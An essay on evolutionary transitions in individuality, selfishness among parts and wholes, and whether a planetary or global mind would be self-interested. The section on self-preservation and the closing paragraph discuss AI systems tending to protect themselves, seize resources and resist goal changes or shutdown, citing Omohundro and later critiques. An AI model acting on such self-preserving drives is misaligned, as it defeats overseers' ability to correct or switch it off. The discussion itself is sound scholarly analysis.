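Ants in a colony seldom compete with one another, but they descend from wasps that lived alone. The cells of an animal's body likewise descend from cells that fed and multiplied for themselves. Evolution has therefore combined self-interested parts into wholes several times, so biologists can study what happened to their self-interest. Heylighen and Campbell examined these cases to find out why such a change is difficult, what made it possible, and how far human society has undergone it.

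Trees and bacteria have no motives, so "selfish" here has Dawkins's meaning, which depends only on effects.

### Why trees grow too tall

A tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours takes some of their sunlight. Over generations the others grow taller too, until each tree gets, on average, as much light as when they were all short. The trees now use more water and nutrients to make wood, and wind and lightning damage them more easily, but a tree that stayed short would be in the shade.

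Heylighen and Campbell use the forest to illustrate suboptimisation. Making each part as successful as possible does not generally make the whole as successful as possible. It does if the parts do not affect one another, or if they are different enough to help each other. A lichen, for example, is an alga and a fungus living together. The alga makes food from carbon dioxide in the air, and the fungus turns some of it into substances the alga cannot make, so anything that helps one also feeds the other. Trees compete because they all need the same light. People also need much the same things as each other, so a global mind made of people would start out more like a forest than a lichen.

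If all the trees stayed at 10 metres, they would all be better off, but an 11-metre mutant would be better off still, and its seedlings would spread. Heylighen and Campbell compare this free-rider problem to a transport system funded by its passengers, in which the passenger who doesn't pay benefits most.

Heylighen and Campbell think that selection among parts usually works faster than selection among wholes, because a whole has many more possible forms than a part. Natural selection therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem by favouring short forests over tall ones. If a tree can be short, medium or tall, a stand of ten trees can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, and chance variation will take a very long time to find the best one.

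This exaggerates the difficulty, since selection between forests only requires some forests to do better than others. But the parts usually reproduce more often than the whole, which is another reason to expect them to win. Many generations of trees can compete in the time it takes one forest to replace another.

### Giving the parts the same instructions

The conflict disappears if something, which Heylighen and Campbell call a shared control, stops the parts from varying independently. If all ten trees had to carry the same gene for height, the stand could take only three forms. A gene for tallness would then get no advantage from shading neighbouring trees, because they would carry it too, so what was best for the gene would also be best for the stand.

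An animal's body comes close to this. All its cells descend from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell that dies without descendants still helps pass on the copies of its genes in the animal's eggs or sperm.

Cells have often joined together during evolution but have rarely divided up the work. Heylighen and Campbell quote the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 separate groups of protists, most of which are single-celled organisms. Seventeen of the groups have multicellular members, but only three, the plants, the fungi and the animals, have developed different kinds of cell in more than a handful of species. Buss wrote that biologists knew virtually nothing about why, so his count does not show that conflict between cells prevented the others from doing so.

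Even cells with identical genes can compete, because some may divide faster than others. Mutations tend to disrupt the chemical signals that control division. Animals in which the signals fail leave fewer offspring, so selection among animals keeps the signals working.

Heylighen and Campbell attribute the harmony of ant and bee colonies partly to the workers' genetic similarity, though they also point out that no social insect has genetically identical workers. Sterility probably matters more. Each worker would benefit from laying her own eggs, but also from preventing her sisters from laying theirs. Workers therefore spread the queen's fertility-suppressing scent among their sisters and eat the eggs their sisters lay. Once none of them can breed, they can pass on their genes only by helping the colony. Some conflict remains even then. Workers favour their closer relatives among the larvae,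 and bees start competing to breed when their queen is removed.

Workers in an insect colony police each other, and each has a selfish reason to do it. Mayer-Kress had no similar explanation for why the members of a global brain would police each other.

### Bacteria that put cheats to use

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, studied an early stage of this kind of change in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants produce a glue that holds their descendants together in a mat, which floats on the surface of the broth, where there is more oxygen. Making glue uses resources, so new mutants that stop making it do well while the other cells keep them afloat. As these new mutants multiply, the mat weakens and collapses.

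The experimenters used the free riders, which made no glue, to seed new mats. Each mat had six days to grow and produce some free riders. The experimenters then moved the free riders to a fresh tube, where some of their descendants had to mutate back into glue-makers within three days. One of these glue-makers founded the next mat. In a first attempt, all 120 lines of descent died out by the sixth round.

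In the main experiment, the researchers replaced each line that failed with a copy of a successful one. They kept 120 lines, in 15 sets of eight, for ten rounds. By the end, the lines left more new mats than their ancestors had, but each mat contained fewer cells. Differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time for the mats and 0.3% for the cells. One line had evolved a genetic switch, in which a run of seven identical letters in one gene easily gained or lost a letter, turning the glue off or on.

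The experimenters ran a second version in which they discarded the free riders and started each new mat from a glue-making cell. These lines also improved, but so did their cells, by enough to explain the lines' improvement. The group's success diverged from that of its cells only when the free riders became part of its life cycle, even though removing them seems a surer way to build a cooperative whole.

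These mats came to depend on their selfish parts, though Russell thought such parts would spoil the whole. The experiment also shows how a whole can acquire something like a good of its own, since what helped a line persist was no longer what helped its cells multiply. However, the experimenters decided what counted as success and replaced the failures every nine days, which no one does to human societies.

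Competition between groups was also not enough by itself. In a follow-up experiment, described in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues made the free-living cells of different lines compete before they formed new mats. This favoured traits that helped cells grow, at the expense of traits that helped the group. Evolving groups therefore seem to benefit from staying separate even while their members disperse. Human groups mix much more, as people change jobs, emigrate and marry outsiders.

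Hammerschmidt, Rose and Paul Rainey later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which discusses the limits of describing such results as a "decoupling" of two kinds of fitness. One difficulty is the choice of timescale. The experimenters measured the cells' success after six days, but a cell that does well for six days leaves no descendants if its line then dies out. Over many rounds, the lines and their cells succeed or fail together. It may therefore be more accurate to describe the conflict as one between short-term and long-term success than as one between the cells and the group.

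### How other genes suppress a selfish one

Genes inside a single organism can also conflict. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as stretches of DNA that spread at the expense of other genes in the same genome, even if they do the organism no good. In some fruit flies, for example, a selfish X chromosome destroys sperm that carry a Y, so the male has mostly daughters, all of which inherit that X. Dawkins used "selfish" more broadly, to include genes that spread by helping the body they are in, as most genes do.

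Biologists once regarded selfish genetic elements as oddities but now find them across the tree of life, according to Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*. Yet biologists can predict much animal behaviour by assuming that animals act as if trying to leave as many descendants as possible. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) used mathematical models to examine how animals can behave this way even though selfish elements are widespread.

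The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed the idea of a "parliament of genes." A selfish gene benefits only a small "cabal" of genes that gain from the same effect. If it leaves the organism with fewer offspring, all the other genes lose, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the selfish gene will tend to spread.

Normally a gene carried on one of a pair of chromosomes reaches half the organism's offspring. In Scott and West's basic model, a selfish gene reaches a larger share, (1 + *t*)/2, but reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. It spreads when:

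*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

If *t* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1, the selfish gene reaches 70 per cent of the offspring and spreads, because 0.1 is less than 0.36. Suppose another gene can switch it off but lowers the organism's fitness by *s*. This suppressor spreads when *s* is less than *c*. A suppressor with an *s* of 0.01 would therefore spread against this selfish gene, but not against one with a *c* of only 0.005. So selfish genes escape suppression only if they do little harm.

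Selfish genes also tend to evolve stronger effects, because a stronger version reaches more offspring. Eventually they become harmful enough that natural selection favors genes that suppress them.

Scott and West then let new selfish genes and new suppressors keep appearing. If both arise at the same rate per gene, a selfish gene strong enough to provoke suppression will on average distort the organism by

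*k* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)

where *k* is the distortion it would cause if nothing opposed it, and *θ* is the cabal's share of the genome. They estimate that the genes that would gain if women had more daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome. The average distortion would then be only about 4 per cent of *k*.

Some evidence from fruit flies supports the models. Crossing different species can produce offspring with a very uneven sex ratio, because the cross separates selfish genes from the suppressors that had hidden their effects. But suppression does not always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that seem to have persisted at stable frequencies, in some cases perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years.

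When suppression works, the organism pursues its own reproduction more consistently, often at the expense of other organisms, because fewer of its genes work against that. An organism can therefore have strong self-interest because selfishness among its parts has little effect, which is nearly the opposite of inheriting self-interest from them.

The comparison with a society of selfish citizens is encouraging in that most citizens have an interest in stopping a thief, but they often gain less from doing so than a gene does from suppressing a selfish one. The suppressing gene gains directly when the body they share has more offspring, whereas someone who reports a tax cheat takes all the trouble himself and shares the benefit with millions of other people. A cabal of rich citizens can also have influence far beyond its share of the population.

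### Cancer as a failure of control

Cells make mistakes when they copy their genes, so the cells of a body become genetically different. Once a cell stops responding to the signals that control division, as in Russell's comparison, further mutations that speed up growth or evade the body's defences spread among its descendants. The resulting tumour is a free rider because it lives on blood and oxygen that other cells supply. It may take only a few years to evolve, while selection for bodies that resist cancer takes many generations.

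That selection is also weak in old age, when most animals have finished reproducing. This helps explain why cancer is more common late in life, and why a control can work well for decades and then fail.

A tumour in a mother's lung normally dies with her, because her child develops from a single egg cell. Biologists have suggested that life cycles return to a single cell partly because this reduces conflict within the body. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* proposes a simpler explanation based on mathematical models, in which shedding one cell at a time keeps the parent group as large as possible. Whatever the reason, the cells of each new body are nearly identical at the start. Societies don't restart in this way, so if Russell was right to compare selfish values to a cancer, parents can pass that cancer on to their children.

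In *The origins of multicellular life* (2014), Rainey suggests that the emergence of the earliest multicellular life cycles, like the alternation between mats and free cells, may explain the origins of cancer. The experiment on bacteria did not test this idea.

### Four restraints on people

Unlike worker ants, people compete to leave offspring even while they cooperate. Heylighen and Campbell think this makes people "profoundly ambivalent" social animals. In their view, human groups hold together mainly through another kind of shared control, the beliefs that people learn from one another.

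Beliefs can become nearly as uniform as genes if people copy the majority. Suppose six out of ten elders in a village share their meat. If each child copies one elder at random, about 60 per cent of the next generation will share. If each child follows the majority, all of them will. In another village where children follow the majority but only four elders share, the custom will die out. Copying the majority therefore removes differences within groups and enlarges small differences between them.

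This works best in small groups whose members watch one another. Larger societies need other restraints as well:

| Restraint | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual monitoring** | People punish or shun cheats they know | Members of large groups never meet |
| **Internal restraint** | People obey when nobody is watching, perhaps from fear of hell | Beliefs diverge as groups grow |
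| **Law** | Officials enforce written rules | There can't be a policeman beside every citizen |
| **Markets** | Competition makes it unprofitable to ask for more than a fair share | Someone must enforce contracts, and booms and busts occur |

The restraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses, but nothing coordinates them. A person's religion, country's laws, workmates and the market may each require different behaviour. Heylighen and Campbell therefore concluded that human society is only weakly integrated, though they saw some trend towards closer integration.

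Restraints also give power to the people who run them. Heylighen and Campbell describe an experiment in which groups of five people, each holding a few playing cards, had to find the best poker hand they could make together. Groups did best when all messages went through one person, even if that person was the least able of the five. A group can therefore benefit from having a coordinator even if he takes a good deal for himself. Their examples of such privileges include the special shops for senior Soviet officials and the pay of American chief executives, who earned about 200 times as much as their lowest-paid workers. A colony's queen has less opportunity for this kind of corruption because she does not give the workers orders.

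### Selfishness at the next level

Shared beliefs can make a group's members less selfish toward each other but the group more selfish toward other groups. Heylighen and Campbell call solidarity "clique selfishness" when it makes members do what is best for their own group, whatever the consequences for others.

Suppose twenty villages in a valley need the same fields. In half of them, people share with everyone. In the other half, they share only with fellow villagers and take outsiders' land whenever they can. The second kind of village will grow at the expense of the first, and after some generations it may be the only kind left. Its people might be generous to one another and even willing to die for one another. The villages would still be selfish, because competition between villages favoured selfishness, not because their inhabitants were selfish towards each other.

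This may be why the patriotism Niebuhr described survives more easily than loyalty to everybody. Similarly, ant workers give up breeding for their colony, but colonies of many species raid and kill their neighbours.

Selection among groups can favour cooperation as well as hostility. Heylighen and Campbell expect conflict when groups use similar tools and compete for the same resources. A fishing village and a farming village might do better by trading than by fighting, as the partners in a lichen do. So the selfishness that reappears at the higher level depends on what the groups compete for and on their having rivals, which a single global mind would lack.

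Heylighen and Campbell see clique selfishness at every level, from families to religions. Workers who see each other daily tend to treat customers, other departments and distant managers as outsiders. In Powers's biscuit company, the bakers might unite against head office and, later the same day, join it against a rival firm. Members of a laboratory may shun a scientist who exposes a colleague's fraud, even though that honesty benefits science as a whole.

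The term covers two things. One is cooperation that serves the members' own selfish wishes, as when people join a clique because its members do one another favours, or when a guild of plumbers keeps out competitors. This is sense (b) of inheriting. The other is loyalty that brings the member no personal gain, such as that of a soldier who dies for his tribe, which fits sense (a) better. Only this second kind needs selection between groups to explain it.

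Biologists disagree about how strong that selection has been. When Heylighen and Campbell wrote, most biologists denied that selection among groups could produce self-sacrifice, and Campbell had earlier attributed self-sacrifice entirely to culture. By 1995, he and Heylighen thought genes might also have contributed in small groups, where people can punish shirkers.

They also cite the old principle that war with outsiders brings peace within a group. Campbell and a colleague had found that scholars of conflict between groups endorsed or reinvented this principle more often than any other. Its popularity isn't evidence that it is true, but the laboratory experiments on loyalty give it some support.

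### Whether people are becoming parts of something larger

Biologists call the formation of a new individual out of older ones an evolutionary transition in individuality. According to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that humans may be undergoing one. They disagree about what the new individual is. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 journal issue on the subject, describes one proposal that whole societies are slowly becoming crude organisms. Another is that a human superorganism, made up of a closed group and its culture, emerged more than 500,000 years ago. The introduction calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue.

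In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood (2021) argue that culture is the driving force and is increasingly bypassing genetic evolution. For example, a short-sighted child can get glasses within a week, while natural selection would need many generations to improve human eyesight. They conclude that culture is taking over from genes as the means of inheritance, and that the evolving individual is therefore changing from the person to the cultural group.

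*Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, later published in *BioScience*, develops the theory. According to Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?*, the researchers expect people to become more dependent on groups and eventually form societal "superorganisms". They call the theory testable and propose ways to measure how fast the change is happening.

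Their evidence that people depend on culture is much stronger than their case that groups are becoming individuals. Cultural practices can spread without any group replacing another. When a country adopts a vaccine invented abroad, culture helps its people survive, but neither country has reproduced or died out. People can also depend on each other without being integrated. City dwellers would starve without farmers, yet both have children of their own and vote for different parties. For Heylighen and Campbell, the decisive change is a shift from selecting individuals to selecting groups, and people's reliance on glasses and hospitals is not evidence that this has happened.

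If Waring and Wood are right, the new individuals would be many rival groups rather than one global mind, so clique selfishness would be a serious risk. Wood does not expect the change to be morally good in itself. He says in Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now* that cultural evolution can produce "both brilliant solutions and brutal consequences".

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers it very unlikely that people will come to live like ants. He thinks a partnership between people and artificial intelligence is a more realistic route to a new individual. Children would have to inherit the partnership, which he thinks would be easy to arrange because parents' devices could copy their algorithms to the children's devices. Selection could then act on the person and the device together.

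*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) extends the idea to humans and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* explains that they compare this possible union to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of plants and animals. It adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey has since argued that a new part need not start out as a separate organism, because a lineage can also produce the part itself and later incorporate it. AI's human origin would therefore not prevent it from becoming such a part.

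*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) sets out the conditions under which selection could act on combinations of people and AI. The combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Present systems meet these conditions poorly. Millions of people use the same few models, and the companies that own them keep replacing them, so children inherit little that is specific to their parents' AI. Which models survive depends far more on the companies' choices and their customers' spending than on how many children the users have.

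Even if such combinations evolved, they could be selfish towards one another, as cliques are, but with more power. Bownds (2025), in a blog post also titled *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes the paper to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of cultures and AI.

A new evolutionary individual might also not have a mind. Many lichens reproduce as a unit, by shedding grains that contain both the alga and the fungus, but nobody supposes that lichens think. Shi (2026) presents *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg, and asks what more a combination of people and AI would need to be a single thinker.

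## Whether a planetary mind without rivals would be self-interested

In the valley of twenty villages, the selfish villages spread because they could take land from the generous ones. A single planetary mind could not become selfish this way, because it would have no other planetary mind to take anything from. That sets it apart from ordinary organisms. A rabbit runs from a fox because its ancestors ran from foxes and left more young than the rabbits that didn't. Animals guard their food and fight over mates for similar reasons.

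Reproduction was the only one of 19 characteristics of a living organism that Russell found missing from human society, and natural selection ordinarily requires it. A society that takes in food, gets rid of waste and stores memories, but has no offspring, has not undergone natural selection.

A planetary mind could still be self-interested even if it had no offspring. A mule is almost always sterile, yet it kicks anyone who frightens it, because its parents came from long lines of animals that protected themselves. A planetary mind would have no planetary ancestors, but it might grow out of nations or networks that had competed with one another, and inherit self-interest from them.

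### The objection to a living planet

Biologists have had a similar argument about the Earth. The scientist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis. Its strong form is that living things together keep the planet fit for life, and that they evolved to do so. On this view, the recycling of carbon and oxygen serves life much as the circulation of blood serves an animal. Like a global mind, Gaia would be the only one of its kind on the planet.

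In 1982, Dawkins objected to the idea that natural selection could produce a planet that regulates itself. He argued that the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few successful ones dotted around, and that the successful planets would also have to reproduce by sending copies of their life to new planets. The same objection applies to the idea that evolution would make a global mind selfish. Nobody knows of any planet where a less selfish global mind died out, or any colony where a more selfish one could spread.

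The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle, in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), quotes this objection and answers both parts of it, although he had held a similar view in the 1980s. He begins with the apparent lack of a population for selection to act on. Everything now alive descends from a single organism or species that lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. Most evolutionary biologists think it had contemporaries, whose descendants have all died out. Life on Earth is therefore the sole survivor of several competing lines, and those lines were a population that selection could act on.

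The lack of reproduction is a harder problem. Doolittle treats all life as one clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. He accepts that a clade cannot reproduce, because any new species descended from it is still part of it. But clades can die out, and in 2014 he proposed that survival alone can act as a kind of selection. Anything that happens to make a clade last longer also gives it more time to acquire further protections.

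Suppose 1,000 islands each have a small society that never meets the others. On 100 of the islands, people store grain in case of bad harvests. Every century, half the societies without stores die out, but only a tenth of those with stores do, and nobody resettles the empty islands.

| | Societies with stores | Societies without |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 100 | 900 |
| **After five centuries** | 59 | 28 |
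| **After ten centuries** | 35 | 1 |

No society has reproduced, yet a rare custom has become almost universal among the survivors.

Even if Doolittle is right, his theory gives little reason to think a global mind would be selfish. Grain stores became the rule only because hundreds of societies without them disappeared, whereas a single global mind would have no rivals to be selected over. If it lasted a thousand years, people could reasonably guess that it had become good at lasting, but they would have no such evidence about a new one.

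A trait that helps a whole to last may harm nobody, as when an island stores grain. Doolittle thinks clades survive longer when they contain many varied species, live in many places and recycle one another's waste. He writes that what looks like altruism in a species is really "self-interest at the clade level". It counts as self-interest in the sense used here only if somebody else loses by it.

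In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) criticise Doolittle's work and distinguish selection by survival from sequential selection. In sequential selection, a system that upsets its own environment collapses and reorganises, perhaps many times, until it settles into a form that lasts. This requires only one planet. A civilisation that ruined its climate might break down, and the survivors might try something else, as Turchin hoped they would after the calamity he described. But the process would stop at any form that lasted, which could be a brutal tyranny, and a bad enough collapse would leave nobody to try again.

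Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, think that objections to calling the Earth an organism from evolutionary critics such as Dawkins are misdirected, because the Earth can be an organism without being the sort of individual that natural selection works on. If they are right, a global mind could be an organism too, but that would be no reason to expect it to be selfish, since organisms are selfish because of natural selection.

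### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

A system with no evolutionary history might still protect itself, because it cannot achieve anything once it no longer exists. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued this about artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives*. He thought sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took steps to prevent it.

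Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that some things are useful for a very wide range of goals. We can therefore partly predict what a minimally rational agent will pursue, even without knowing its ultimate goals.

Suppose a global mind wants only to keep the atmosphere steady for ten thousand years. It will need satellites, power stations and people to run them, and it will fail if people dismantle it before then. It therefore has a reason to stop them, even though it has no ancestors and does not value its own existence.

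Strictly speaking, this is not self-interest. If the global mind discovered that its own power stations were the main threat to the atmosphere, it would have a reason to shut itself down, whereas an egoist would not. But if it flooded people's homes to build a hydroelectric dam, the harm to them would be the same either way.

The global mind would not have inherited this behaviour from its members either. A global mind made up of saints would need land and power to feed the hungry, just as one made up of misers would need them for its own goals. Unless the saints also gave it the goal of harming nobody, it might take what it needed from others. Russell's remedy, that people evolve inwardly, might therefore not be enough.

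The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks instrumental convergence is weaker than its advocates claim. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that randomly chosen basic desires would bias an agent's choices in certain directions but not guarantee any particular choice. The paper's own argument does not depend on random desires, but it accepts a related limit. If we know which way an incentive pushes but not how strongly, we cannot predict what the agent will do.

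Two other recent papers question how much follows from the usefulness of a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, which is very different from pursuing them to the point of catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that one would also have to know how an agent weighs conflicting goals. A global mind that wanted to keep the atmosphere steady but also to obey its members might let them switch it off.

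A mind made of people would get its goals at least partly from its members, most of whom want to stay alive and want the network to work, so it would probably be more inclined to preserve itself than an agent with random desires. But Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that pursues its goals fairly consistently, which a collective may not do. Powers denied that societies have goals at all, and a market can prefer each of two baskets of goods to the other.

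Heylighen expected the global brain to serve only its members' wishes. Even such a brain would have some reason to keep itself running, since it could not serve anyone once it stopped. It might obstruct a minority who wanted to dismantle it, on behalf of a majority who did not.

### Peace inside without an enemy outside

A global mind would have to hold together before it could act on any goal. Heylighen and Campbell start from the sociologist William Graham Sumner's principle that war with outsiders brings peace within a group. They argue that biological and cultural evolution have given people loyalties suited to conflict between groups, and that these loyalties hinder global integration. Insecure leaders and their rivals can also play up a foreign threat to win support, which keeps nations hostile to each other.

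Heylighen and Campbell understood Turchin to predict that nations would inevitably unite under a world government, and they doubted it. They could find no "node of selection" for the world as a whole, meaning a level at which whole systems survive or fail. Firms seem to have one, because badly run firms go bankrupt and others take their customers. City-states and nations plausibly have one too. But humanity as a whole has no better-organised rival to replace it if it organises itself badly.

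A global mind without rivals would therefore be less likely to be selfish in sense (a), in which the whole pursues its own good, because competition would not favour that selfishness. But sense (c), in which the members' selfishness damages the whole, would be more likely, because there would be no enemy to help keep the members' selfishness in check.

A shared danger might unite people in place of an enemy. An approaching asteroid would threaten everybody, and nobody would gain from letting it hit. Uniting against a danger that people cause is harder. Climate change threatens every country, but governments still argue about who should pay to limit it. In *Superorganism*, Corning (2023) writes that people already belong to an emerging global superorganism, but that the greatest threat they face may be each other, if they return to tribalism and violent conflict. He proposes a new global social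 contract.

Heylighen and Campbell suggest teaching people how these self-destructive loyalties work and offering them a plausible design for a world government that could right injustices without war. Unlike patriotism, which asks people for sacrifices, the design should appeal strongly to their own well-being and that of their descendants. If this worked, people would support the world government for what it did for them, and few would want to die for it. The result would be closer to sense (b), in which the whole serves its members' wishes, than to sense (a).

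### Whether rival global brains would last

There might, however, be more than one global brain. In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen considers whether federations of countries could each build an intelligent network with its own rules. He thinks such a split would not last, citing the Cold War. The capitalist and communist blocs seemed roughly matched, but technology advances exponentially, so small differences in speed grow into wide gaps. Once one bloc is visibly more successful, the other comes under pressure to open up and copy it. Heylighen adds that the growing exchange of ideas, goods and services makes it harder to keep countries apart.

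The gap widens if one bloc keeps growing faster. If two blocs start level, and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the first will be about 63 per cent larger after fifty years. But copying is often quicker than inventing, so a bloc that opens up may start to grow faster than the leader. China learned from its rivals without joining them. In the late 1970s it began opening its economy, which became the world's second-largest, but it kept its own political system and blocked many foreign websites. Falling behind does not always force a country to open up. North Korea has stayed largely closed for decades, although its people are far poorer than South Koreans.

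Heylighen's earlier work with Campbell gives another reason for doubt. The two argued that people communicate more easily with those who share their beliefs, and that this communication strengthens the beliefs and makes outsiders harder to talk to. If so, a better network could make groups more divided. They also thought the web might start a global pattern of cooperation by spreading beneficial beliefs across the world with little distortion, but they expected major conflicts along the way.

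If rival global brains lasted, each would have outsiders to fear and exploit, so we would have much more reason to expect them to be selfish. Even two or three rivals could enter an arms race, though natural selection would have little effect among so few.

If Heylighen is right and only one global brain survives, it will have won a contest, as life on Earth has in Doolittle's account. Suppose ten alliances fight over the world's water, and the most ruthless absorbs the others. It will still have its army, its spies and its habit of taking other people's water after the last rival surrenders. A global brain that grew out of a voluntary union would have a different history and perhaps different habits. Whether a global brain had rivals while it was forming may therefore matter as much as whether it has any now.

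### Whom a planetary egoist could harm

A global mind with no foreigners left to exploit could still exploit its own members, but Heylighen thinks it would have good reason not to. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* (2000), he relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds, roughly, that a system needs a range of responses as wide as the range of problems it faces. A global organism would therefore be most likely to survive if its members developed freely and tried many different strategies. An ant colony, for example, finds food more efficiently when some ants leave the usual trail.

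This would give a selfish global mind a reason to value variety, but not every person. If ten thousand people know how to grow a certain kind of rice, losing one of them doesn't reduce the range of strategies. Heylighen says the global brain could tolerate hermits and others who chose to stay outside it, provided they did not endanger the people inside, as criminals or people with mental disturbances might. Whether outsiders were tolerated would then depend largely on who decided what counted as a danger, and a global mind that cared mainly about its own survival might count its critics as dangerous.

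Other species would have even less protection, because they are not members. An egoist would look after the bees that pollinate its crops but not a frog it had no use for. Heylighen concedes that society's effect on the global ecosystem appears unsustainable, but reports that several authors expect society and Gaia to reach symbiosis. Doolittle counts humans among the species that are destructive to the whole and, like Russell, makes a comparison with cancer.

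Future people might do better under a selfish global mind than under an obliging one. An obliging mind, in sense (b), would serve the people now alive, who may want cheap coal and all the water in the aquifer, while people born in 300 years cannot ask it for anything. A selfish mind that expected to exist in 300 years would need those people as its parts, so it would have a reason to leave them some water. However, it would value them only as replacements and might decide that it needed far fewer.

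### Whether to destroy a society that became an organism

Garrido's case for killing a society that became an organism does not require the organism to be selfish. He started from the premise that society should be a tool for enlarging individual power and freedom, and is not worth maintaining otherwise. Since an organism has to limit its parts, he would have spared only one that made every individual freer and more powerful. He feared that people might live in it safely and comfortably but have no reason to live.

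Heylighen answers this kind of fear in the FAQ, without mentioning Garrido. He accepts that a global brain would need common rules, but argues that well-chosen rules increase freedom. Requiring everyone to drive on the same side of the road, for example, restricts drivers slightly but lets them travel safely almost anywhere. In *The superorganism*, he adds that closer integration would mainly restrict dictators and robber barons, because organisations that depend on one another find it harder to dominate. He blames totalitarian regimes on selfish individuals with too much power. He also thinks the Soviet economy lacked feedback, because its planners gave orders with little regard for their effects.

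The traffic rule is a good answer to Garrido's assumption that a system which limits what people may do leaves them less free. But it is an unusually easy case, since it barely inconveniences drivers and helps them all. A rule that clears a village for a reservoir takes away the villagers' homes and gives cheap electricity to people elsewhere, so whether it increases freedom depends on whose freedom one counts.

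Garrido's condition that a society must enlarge everyone's power and freedom is also too strict. It would rule out the abolition of slavery, which reduced the power of slave owners, and laws against burglary, which restrict burglars. If he required only that freedom increase on the whole, he and Heylighen would agree about whether people should live in a social organism and disagree only about which rules it should have.

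Garrido could have made a better argument from the lack of rivals. People who dislike their country's rules can sometimes move to another country, and so many East Germans left that their government built a wall to stop them. Nobody could emigrate from a planetary organism. Heylighen's account of the Cold War also relies on people seeing which of two systems does better. The members of a single global brain would have nothing to compare it with, so it might lack some of the feedback that the Soviet planners lacked. Allowing some communities to live by different rules would partly make up for this.

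Killing the organism could also do great harm. Billions of people might by then depend on it for food and medicine, and if Omohundro is right about systems with goals, it might defend itself. People could dismantle it most easily early on, when they would have the least evidence about whether it would harm them.
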